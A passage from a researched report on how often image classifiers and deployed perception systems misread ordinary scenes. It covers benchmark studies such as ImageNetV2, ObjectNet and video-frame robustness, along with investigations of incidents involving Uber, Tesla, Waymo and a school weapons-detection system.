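The team then asked 40 new annotators about each picture. The original measurements had put average selection frequency at 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new ones gave 85.2% and 80.7%, which put ImageNetV2 clearly below ImageNet instead of slightly above it. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Two ways of correcting for the remaining noise cut it further, one to 4.6 points and the other to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

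The size of the correction depends on a statistical model, but the original data also suggest that noisier selection makes models look worse. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original annotators instead of ten, which added noise to the selection, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, although the models and the pool of candidates were the same.

The remaining drop may be a real weakness, or it may shrink further. The team did not model how some annotators say yes more readily than others. ImageNet's pictures had also satisfied annotators when ImageNet was built and others years later, while the new pictures had to satisfy only the later group.

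When a picture has a low selection frequency, fewer people recognize it as its labelled class. Some of the extra errors on ImageNetV2 were therefore on pictures that are less obvious to people too, and these errors do not meet the third of the four conditions for natural adversarial inputs.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, offer another explanation for the same drop. Many photographs show several things that have ImageNet labels, but ordinary scoring accepts only one label. A manual check they cite found more than one valid label for 30.0% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of 1,000 ImageNetV2 pictures. They then tested 315 models by checking as many of each model's top answers as the picture had valid labels. This narrowed the gap between the two sets substantially.

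The two explanations may overlap, because annotators may hesitate over a picture in which the labelled object is one of several, so their effects can't simply be added together. The second explanation applies well beyond this replica. Anzaku and colleagues also cite *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for the finding that nearly half of leading classifiers' remaining errors on ImageNet were correct names for objects the label had left out.

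### Stress tests and surveys

People who build filtered sets can reply that the sets are useful even though they were never meant to measure prevalence. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to see how models perform once the easy images are removed, including those a model can get right from the background alone. Lau and colleagues wanted to measure worst-case performance on unaltered photographs.

Filtering is justified for several uses. A filtered set can prove that there are clear, unaltered photographs that many models get wrong. It gives researchers enough failures to study their causes, where a random sample might contain only a handful, and it can show whether a new training method corrects known mistakes. It also suits questions about attackers, who can choose which photographs to use.

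The defence is weaker when people rank models. A ranking on a filtered set has to exclude the filter model, and preferably closely related models, and it may change with a different filter. The worst case also depends on the model. Natural Adversarial Objects is close to a worst case only for EfficientDet-D7. For any other detector, the worst case would be a set of that detector's own confident mistakes, which nobody has collected.

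The defence doesn't cover claims about how reliable a model is in everyday use. Hendrycks and colleagues report that DenseNet-121's accuracy falls by about 90 percentage points on ImageNet-A. The figure is correct for that set, but with the same DenseNet-121 it would have been smaller if the students had kept some of the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

The builders' one argument about prevalence is that ordinary test sets are also selected, but for easier images. ImageNet's annotators kept pictures that most of them could match to the label at a glance, so a high score on ImageNet may overstate a model's accuracy as much as a score on ImageNet-A understates it. An unfiltered benchmark is closer to a survey, but it covers only the photographs that its collectors thought worth keeping.

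## How often do models fail on images nobody selected for difficulty?

Measured failure rates range from about 0.5% to 71% on photographs and video frames that researchers gathered without looking for a model's mistakes. Part of this variation is due to some models being better than others. Much of the rest depends on where the images came from and whether researchers counted any mismatch with the official label as a failure or only answers that people find plainly wrong.

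### Pictures that almost every model gets right or wrong

An average error rate doesn't show whether different models fail on the same pictures. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 models picture by picture on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They chose the models for their differences, including a vision transformer, a highly compressed network, CLIP and a network trained to resist crafted adversarial examples. They counted 46.0% of the pictures as "trivial", meaning that at least 10 of the 11 models classified them correctly, and 11.5% as "impossible", meaning that at least 10 misclassified them. The models were more divided on the other 42.5%. Elsewhere, the paper uses a stricter definition of both terms that requires all the models to be right or all to be wrong.

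Models that made unrelated mistakes would agree far less often. The team also trained 13 networks, most of them versions of ResNet-18, with changes to the training procedure, the data or the design. Their average accuracy was 69.05%. If all pictures were equally hard and the networks' errors were independent, all 13 would be right on only

0.6905¹³ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8% of the pictures, and they would almost never all be wrong. In fact they were all right on 48.2% and all wrong on 14.3%. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the pictures rather than in the details of any one network.

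The shares of trivial and impossible pictures still depend on which models are tested. If a picture counts as impossible only when every model misses it, the impossible share can't exceed the best model's error rate, and adding models can only lower it. Greedy Soups, a classifier from 2022, matches ImageNet's label on 90.9% of the validation pictures, so including it would limit the impossible share to 9.1%. Likewise, the trivial share can't exceed the weakest model's accuracy. With the 66 classifiers that Guo tested, the impossible share fell to 3.8%, and to 0.4% if only pictures of a single, correctly labelled object count.

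The 11.5% reported by Meding and colleagues probably includes many more labelling mistakes than they thought. They found that label errors had only a minor effect, but they identified those errors with an automated tool, which probably missed many. Guo's results suggest that wrong labels are common among images that every model gets wrong.

People can often tell which pictures networks will misclassify. Nine people each saw 149 pairs of pictures and chose the picture in each pair that they thought would be easier for a network to classify. Each pair had one picture that every network in the ResNet-18 group had classified correctly and one that every network in the group had misclassified. The participants were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%.

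In a follow-up, eight people described 300 pictures. After the team removed known label errors, the networks' average accuracy was 64% on pictures with a clear main subject and 37% on those without one. It was 61% where the object's presentation seemed normal and 34% where it seemed very odd.

Many of the failures are thus on pictures that look awkward to people too. These pictures can still be natural adversarial inputs, since people can often easily tell what a cluttered photograph shows. But in some apparent errors on cluttered pictures, the model may have correctly named another object in view.

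### How serious the remaining ImageNet errors are

For *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, made on a part of the ImageNet validation set where a picture can have several accepted labels, to find out how many were real. The panel excused 298 because the model's answer was correct, the picture was unclear or the original label was faulty, which left 378 real mistakes.

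The panel had to do some research before excusing some of the answers. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being one. The panel recognized a bridge in the background, identified the city and found pictures of its taxis, which were the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

The panel then classified 155 of the 378 real mistakes as "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the class definitions. For example, ViT-3B labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The other 223 were "minor", such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog.

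The panel also sorted the mistakes by type:

- 64.0% confused two similar classes.
- 14.3% involved an object that has no ImageNet label but resembles one that does, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster".
- 13.8% seemed to come from misleading clues, such as a "desktop computer" label on a scene that contained a desk and a screen but no such computer.
- 7.9% involved an unusual example of the correct class.

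A major mistake is close to a natural adversarial input as the four conditions define it, so these counts allow a rough estimate of how common such inputs are. With the corrected labels, ViT-3B's error rate was 2.1%, and 41% of its errors were major, so it made major mistakes on about 0.9% of the pictures, or one in 120. The panel reviewed Greedy Soups the same way and ended with 249 mistakes, 35.7% of them major. That model's error rate was 1.4%, so it made major mistakes on about 0.5% of the pictures, or one in 200.

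Greedy Soups made fewer mistakes than ViT-3B, but the share of mistakes that were major did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign that better models eliminate major mistakes first.

Both estimates may be somewhat low. The reviewers could see the model's answer and confidence while judging a picture, which may have made them more willing to accept the answer. They also didn't review pictures a model had apparently got right, so they would have missed any on which it had repeated a wrong label. However, the line between major and minor is a matter of judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that others might draw it elsewhere.

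Some scores are badly misleading without a review. The team found that 797 of the validation pictures also appear in ImageNet's training set, each under a different label. A ResNet-50 gave the expected validation label for only 26.9% of these pictures, but its accuracy was 80.1% on the duplicates the team could check when they accepted any valid label. In many cases the model was giving the label it had learned for that same picture, and that label was reasonable.

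The panel found similar results on ImageNetV2, the attempted replica of ImageNet. It reviewed a sample of 100 apparent errors by ViT-3B, excused 47, and rated 22 of the remaining 53 as major.

These models also did well compared with people. Greedy Soups scored 98.6% on 1,000 images from the validation set, against 97.4% for the best human labeller from an earlier study. The human's errors were mostly on animals and other organisms, where telling similar species apart takes expertise. On objects, the human was slightly ahead, at 99.0% against 98.8%. A model that makes fewer mistakes than a person overall can still make some that the person would not.

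### ObjectNet

ImageNet's pictures tend to show objects from typical angles in typical places, so error rates on it may be lower than in ordinary use. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed a test set, *ObjectNet*, to remove this advantage. They paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects at home. An app randomly chose which of four rooms to put each object in, which of 50 orientations to turn it to and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from. Workers saw a written description of the object but no picture, so that they would not look for a typical example.

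The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. The kept photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The people who checked the photographs were told to be permissive, so that the set would not favour objects that are easy to recognize. Many workers who lacked an object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team discarded these photographs because models recognize them very easily, which slightly biased the set toward difficult images.

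On the 113 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 got only 29% right. Within each class, accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Limiting the test to settings that suited the classifiers restored most of the lost accuracy. Retraining on ObjectNet photographs helped less than retraining on new data usually does. After its last layer was retrained on 64 photographs per class, ResNet-152 still scored only 50%.

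Part of the drop came from asking classifiers to label a whole scene. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave classifiers only the contents of the box. This raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the figures that Barbu and colleagues had published. In Borji's own tests on whole and cropped photographs, the gain was 20 to 30 points. This gain was larger because his scores for whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues. He may have scored lower because he didn't average over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on bananas rose especially sharply, from 26.88% to 70.3%.

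Cropping didn't close the gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet, even when a person who knew the correct label drew the boxes. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, Borji (2020) estimated that at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the original scores.

Some of the remaining errors are weak evidence about the models. Borji found photographs with wrong labels and others, including one of a tennis racket, that he thought people would find extremely hard to recognize. Some classes, such as bath towels and dishcloths, are also easy to confuse. Barbu and colleagues report that seven people scored about 95%, but they call the result preliminary. Those people were also naming the objects in a scene, which may be easier than giving one label to an isolated object.

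Newer models do much better. The largest PE-core model scored 88.2% in 2025, an error rate of about 12%, compared with 71% for ResNet-152. The two tests may have used different procedures, but that wouldn't explain most of such a large difference. PE-core's score is still below the preliminary human figure.

Neither error rate measures how common natural adversarial inputs are in household photographs, and nobody graded the errors by seriousness. ObjectNet's images were not chosen because a model failed on them, but they deliberately include many more unusual views than people ordinarily see. Because the app picked orientations at random, a chair is lying on its back far more often in ObjectNet than in most homes.

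### Neighbouring frames of a video

Video gives a model many chances to fail on the same scene. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one random frame from each of several thousand videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, the furthest about 0.3 seconds away. Four people compared each neighbouring frame with the central one and discarded it if the scene had visibly changed or the label was wrong. This left 1,109 groups of nearly identical frames in the ImageNet-Vid-Robust dataset and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust.

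The team gave a model credit for a group of frames only if it classified every frame correctly. Compared with accuracy on the central frame alone, the median drop was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust, according to the paper's summary. The YTBB-Robust figure may be too low, because the drops listed in the paper for individual models on that dataset have a median of about 15 points.

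Scoring the worst frame is itself a way of selecting failures. Suppose that a model misclassifies 1% of frames and that its errors are independent. The probability that a window of 21 frames contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19

The model would get 99% of frames right but only 81% of windows, an 18-point drop that is larger than either median.

Errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. The frames show the same object in almost the same pose, light and surroundings, so whatever misled the model in one is usually still there in the next. The best classifier on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a ResNet-152 with further training on similar videos, got 84.8% of the central frames right. If its errors were independent, it would have classified all 21 frames correctly in about 3% of windows (0.848²¹), but it did so in 70.2%.

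The same scores indicate roughly how long errors last. The central frames were chosen at random, so the classifier's 15.2% error rate on them estimates its error rate on frames in general. It made at least one error in 29.8% of windows. Dividing 15.2 by 29.8 suggests that about half the frames were wrong in windows that contained an error. In the example with independent errors, an affected window would average only 1.1 wrong frames out of 21.

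Correlation therefore makes the drop smaller but the errors harder to remove. A majority vote over 21 frames would correct an isolated error but could still be wrong when the error appears in most of those frames.

Whether errors occur in consecutive frames also changes the number of separate failures. At 30 frames per second, a 1% error rate gives 1,080 wrong frames an hour. Independent errors would cause nearly 1,080 separate incidents, while errors in runs of 20 frames would cause 54, each lasting two thirds of a second. Neither a count of wrong frames nor a score for the worst frame can distinguish between these cases.

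Another way to measure the problem is to test frames at a fixed distance from one that the model classified correctly. Shankar and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues that did this and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Shankar and colleagues object that nobody had reviewed those frames, so some might have changed visibly. If so, the true effect is even smaller than 3%. They also object that the method can overlook errors scattered across different frames, which matters for a system that may act on any single frame. But testing at a fixed distance is the better way to measure how often a typical frame fails.

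The human review ruled out visible changes in the scene as the main cause of the drop for the ResNet-152 with extra video training, since discarding changed and mislabelled frames reduced the drop by only one or two points. Missing labels could have been a larger problem. The reviewers added labels to 41% of the central frames they kept for YTBB-Robust. Without those labels, a model could have lost credit for naming an object that was in view.

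### Comparing the estimates

Of the estimates in the table, the expert panel's count of major mistakes comes closest to the prevalence of natural adversarial inputs, because the reviewers checked both the image and the seriousness of the error. The other rows also include milder errors, and some include mislabeled images or images that people find hard. All but one of the rows describe models from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current error rates.

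| Source of images | Model and date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 11 varied models, tested in 2021 | All models, or all but one, missed the single official label | 11.5% |
| ImageNet validation subset with several accepted labels | ViT-3B, 2022 | Answer still wrong after expert review | 2.1% |
| Same subset | ViT-3B, 2022 | Experts found the answer obviously wrong | about 0.9% |
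| Same subset | Greedy Soups, 2022 | Experts found the answer obviously wrong | about 0.5% |
| ObjectNet, household objects in random poses | ResNet-152, 2016 | Top answer differed from the official label | 71% |
| ObjectNet | PE-core, 2025 | Top answer differed from the official label | about 12% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, web videos | ResNet-152 with video training, 2019 | Wrong on a randomly chosen frame | 15.2% |
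| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | ResNet-152 with video training, 2019 | Wrong on at least one of up to 21 similar frames | 29.8% |
| YTBB-Robust, YouTube videos | ResNet-152 with video training, 2019 | Wrong on a randomly chosen frame | 7.1% |
| YTBB-Robust | ResNet-152 with video training, 2019 | Wrong on at least one of up to 21 similar frames | 15.3% |

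## What have deployed systems misread with no attacker present?

Deployed systems have mistaken the moon for a traffic light and a crisp packet for a gun, although nobody had set out to fool them. News reports often put such misreadings together with accidents that had a different cause. Without an attacker, a system can still go wrong in three ways:

- It misreads a scene that its sensors show clearly.
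- Glare, fog or smoke spoils what its sensors record.
- It reads the scene correctly and then makes a bad decision.

A misread image meets the four conditions for a natural adversarial input only if it is clear. An image spoiled by glare usually doesn't qualify, because a person couldn't easily tell what it shows either. The test applies to the image the camera recorded, which may be nearly white even when the driver has a good view of a truck through the windscreen. A bad decision based on a correct reading also doesn't qualify, because the system didn't misperceive anything.

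Most of the detailed evidence comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends safety improvements, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and investigates possible defects. Both usually begin investigating after a crash or a complaint, so they seldom learn of harmless misreadings. Many of the recalls described here were software updates, which a company can install without taking its vehicles back.

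### The moon and the billboard

In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of his car mistaking a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light. The car's display kept showing amber lights ahead, and he said the car kept trying to slow down. Another owner filmed a Tesla braking for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. Nobody was hurt in either case.

Both scenes fit the strict definition because they were clear, nobody had arranged them to fool a car, and a human driver would have driven on. However, the only evidence is two videos from owners, which don't show how confident the software was.

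The billboard case also shows that whether an output is an error depends on the system's task. A detector that labels a picture of a stop sign "stop sign" is arguably right, but a car must also distinguish such a picture from a real sign that applies to its lane.

### The crisp packet

On 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a packet of crisps as possibly carrying a gun.

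Omnilert, which supplies the software, said that its reviewers had looked at the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team. That team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

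Omnilert said the system had worked as designed, because its purpose is to flag possible weapons for people to check. The safety team did catch the mistake, but the cancellation didn't stop the principal from acting on the original alert, which led police to point guns at a teenager.

The case fits the strict definition only if people could easily read the image. The district's team evidently thought it was easy, but Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded the same alert as a possible gun, so the image may have been harder for people to read than the phrase "crisp packet" suggests.

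### The pedestrian in Tempe

The NTSB documented a misreading in unusual detail when it investigated a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB used the recorded data to reconstruct how the system classified her and predicted her path.

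| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
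| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, though "bicycle" was an understandable label because she was pushing one. The changes of label did more damage than any single label. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions, so it lost the evidence of the woman's movement with each new label, even though she was walking across the road the whole time.

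The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. She wasn't, so it would not have assigned her that goal even if it had labeled her correctly. It could still have predicted that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian and used her measured speed.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. It relied on the human operator to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

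A correct prediction when the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, would have left room to stop. The car was about 48 metres away and would have needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's limits on automatic braking. Those limits capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone, rather than the misclassification, as the immediate cause, METRO Magazine reported. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. The agency also cited Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's poor oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's impairment and decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

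Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with changes to the software. The new version keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, considers that pedestrians may cross away from a crosswalk, and no longer delays emergency braking. In a simulation of the crash, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash that its engineers already knew in detail. The result shows that they fixed this failure, but it is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual scene.

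The Tempe crash comes close to the strict definition. Nobody had arranged the scene to deceive the car, street lights lit the dry road, and the system reported no sensor failures. However, most of the changing labels came from lidar, which doesn't produce an ordinary picture a person can read at a glance. Misclassification alone also doesn't explain the death, which depended on the rules for predicting movement and braking as well.

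### The trailer in Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which controlled the car's steering and speed but left him responsible for watching the road.

People often cite the fatal Tesla crash in Williston as a case where an ordinary scene fooled a camera. That explanation came from Tesla, whose statement, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tesla confirms first 'Autopilot' death after Model S slams into tractor trailer*, said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) also reported Tesla's account that the camera had failed to tell the trailer from the sky.

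In its report on the crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB concluded that the car's automation "was not designed to, and did not," identify the crossing truck. Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic braking to recognize slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane. The car could also brake for an object it could not classify as a vehicle, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The car's data contained no sign that the system had detected the truck as either a moving or stationary object.

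There is little evidence about the lighting. A witness driving behind the truck told investigators that sun glare was not a problem. The NTSB calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other and react, so a person should have been able to notice the truck easily. Tesla's explanation could still be right, because a white trailer can blend into a bright sky in a camera's image even when there is no glare in a driver's eyes. Investigators recovered some pictures from the car's camera, but none showed the crash. Nobody can therefore check whether the camera recorded the trailer clearly, so Williston is a possible but unconfirmed case of a natural adversarial input.

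The limitation was common at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed automatic braking to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. A system could therefore fail to detect a large truck crossing its path in daylight and still work as its makers intended. NHTSA found no defect and closed its investigation, which covered 43,781 Teslas.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, it detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB also criticized a design that let him stop paying attention for so long. In September 2016 Tesla updated the software to warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel. After three warnings, the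 software disabled automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The changes the NTSB describes were meant to keep drivers attentive, not to help the car recognize a crossing truck.

A similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Tesla that hit the side of a semitrailer and lost its roof passing underneath. This time the car's forward-facing video survived, and investigators used it to estimate the truck's speed at 11 mph. Because people could make out the truck in the footage, this crash is a stronger candidate for the strict definition than Williston. It still isn't clear that the software misread the truck, since a system built to respond to traffic in its own lane might ignore crossing vehicles.

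### Tesla's cameras in low visibility

NHTSA's largest open inquiry into poor sensing concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also requires the driver to supervise. FSD relies on cameras alone. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. It upgraded the evaluation on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

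The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. That crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not submit its report to the regulator until 27 June 2024.

FSD has a separate function that should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this function fails. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't recognize that common conditions had impaired the cameras or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. When NHTSA examined Tesla's responses, it found more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

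Tesla began developing an update to the warning function the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it, and was concerned that the updated version might still fail. The agency thought there may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data had prevented the company from identifying relevant crashes consistently. It planned to examine six other recent incidents that might be related.

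In July 2026 NHTSA was still gathering evidence and had not ordered a remedy. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked about glare, fog and airborne dust, conditions it called relatively common. It also asked about "direct photon counting", a technique that Tesla had said would eliminate the loss of camera performance in glare, and requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021.

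These crashes belong with poor sensing because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. The agency notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. Some of the nine crashes might still fit the strict definition of a naturally occurring adversarial input if the camera images are readable. NHTSA asked Tesla for video of each crash, which could settle this.

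The inquiry also raises a problem similar to a classifier giving a wrong answer with high confidence. A camera system with poor visibility can hand control back to the driver only if it detects the problem in time. NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene.

### Flashing lights, smoke and a dim signal

In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Fujitsu tested whether the flashing lights of emergency vehicles disrupt car detectors. They wanted to find a possible reason why Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. They tested driver-assistance features in five commercial dashcams and four openly available object detectors. As the lights flashed, a detector's confidence score for the car rose and fell, sometimes dropping below the threshold for reporting a car. The effect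 was strongest in the dark.

The result shows that flashing lights can cause such a failure, but not that they caused the Tesla crashes. The failure may also switch between the two categories within a second, as the lights go on and off. It is poor sensing when glare covers the vehicle in the image, but the frame meets the strict definition if a person can still easily make out the vehicle.

In July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox issued a software recall because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). "Confused by smoke" could mean that the vehicles mistake a clearly visible plume for a solid object, which would be a misreading of a clear scene, or that thick smoke hides the road, which would be a sensing problem. The recall is therefore not a confirmed case of a natural adversarial input.

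A fault in a traffic light can also make it hard to see. In May 2026 a video appeared to show a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, running a red light in Dallas. Waymo replied that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the *Dallas Observer* article *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. If people in the video could easily see that the light was red, the case could still meet the strict definition despite Waymo's explanation. The car's camera footage would be better evidence than a bystander's video, which may have recorded the light at a different exposure.

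### Flooded roads and construction zones

Several of Waymo's problems in 2026 seem to have involved bad decisions rather than misreadings. On 20 April an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, at roughly 40 mph. In May the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As interim measures, it tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

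Despite these measures, Waymo suspended service in Dallas, Houston, Austin and three other cities later that month, after online videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. According to the *Dallas Observer*, the company had thought it could fix the software without interrupting service. It expected to resume service soon.

Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* suggests that the San Antonio car's system correctly recognized that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down without stopping. If that account is right, the flood was not a natural adversarial input, and better recognition of water would not have helped.

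The cause is less clear for construction zones. Head Topics reports that Waymos entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, starting in Phoenix in early April, when one drove past a sign closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but in May its vehicles entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company then expanded a recall to more than 3,000 vehicles. A car could enter a closed lane because it misread the scene and missed the closure sign, or because it read the sign but wrongly treated it as not applying. The car's path alone can't show which happened. Head Topics attributes the incidents to gaps in the cars' "driving logic", which would make them decision failures.

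The same difficulty arises with Avride, which supplies automated cars for Uber's service in Dallas. In May 2026 federal investigators were examining 16 crashes involving its vehicles since December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. The cars had moved into other vehicles' lanes, failed to slow for traffic and hit stationary objects, even though a person was monitoring the system each time. The investigators wrote of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes how the cars drove, not what they perceived. Some of the collisions with stationary objects could have happened because a detector missed the object, and others because the car planned its path poorly.

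In some incidents, the car may have read an unusual situation correctly but could not handle it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. People had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. A month later, near a school in Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at about 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had climbed out of a stopped car, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, which also concerns its decisions rather than its perception.

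### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

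Waymo's description of the fault suggests that it lay in the decision to drive on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), vehicles that were stopped or stopping for a bus would drive on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had evidently recognized some reason to stop, so an initial failure to recognize the bus cannot explain these cases. The cars may have lost track of the lights or the arm afterwards, but the cases do not fit the strict definition unless the cars' records show such a misreading.

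Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The Austin district soon reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked the company to stop operating around schools when children were arriving or leaving. On 24 November, Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

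Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The incidents continued, and the NTSB began its own investigation into one on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving Austin's school buses.

In at least one of that month's incidents, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics. Other drivers had also failed to stop. Improving the car's recognition of buses would not prevent a remote worker's mistake.

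On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

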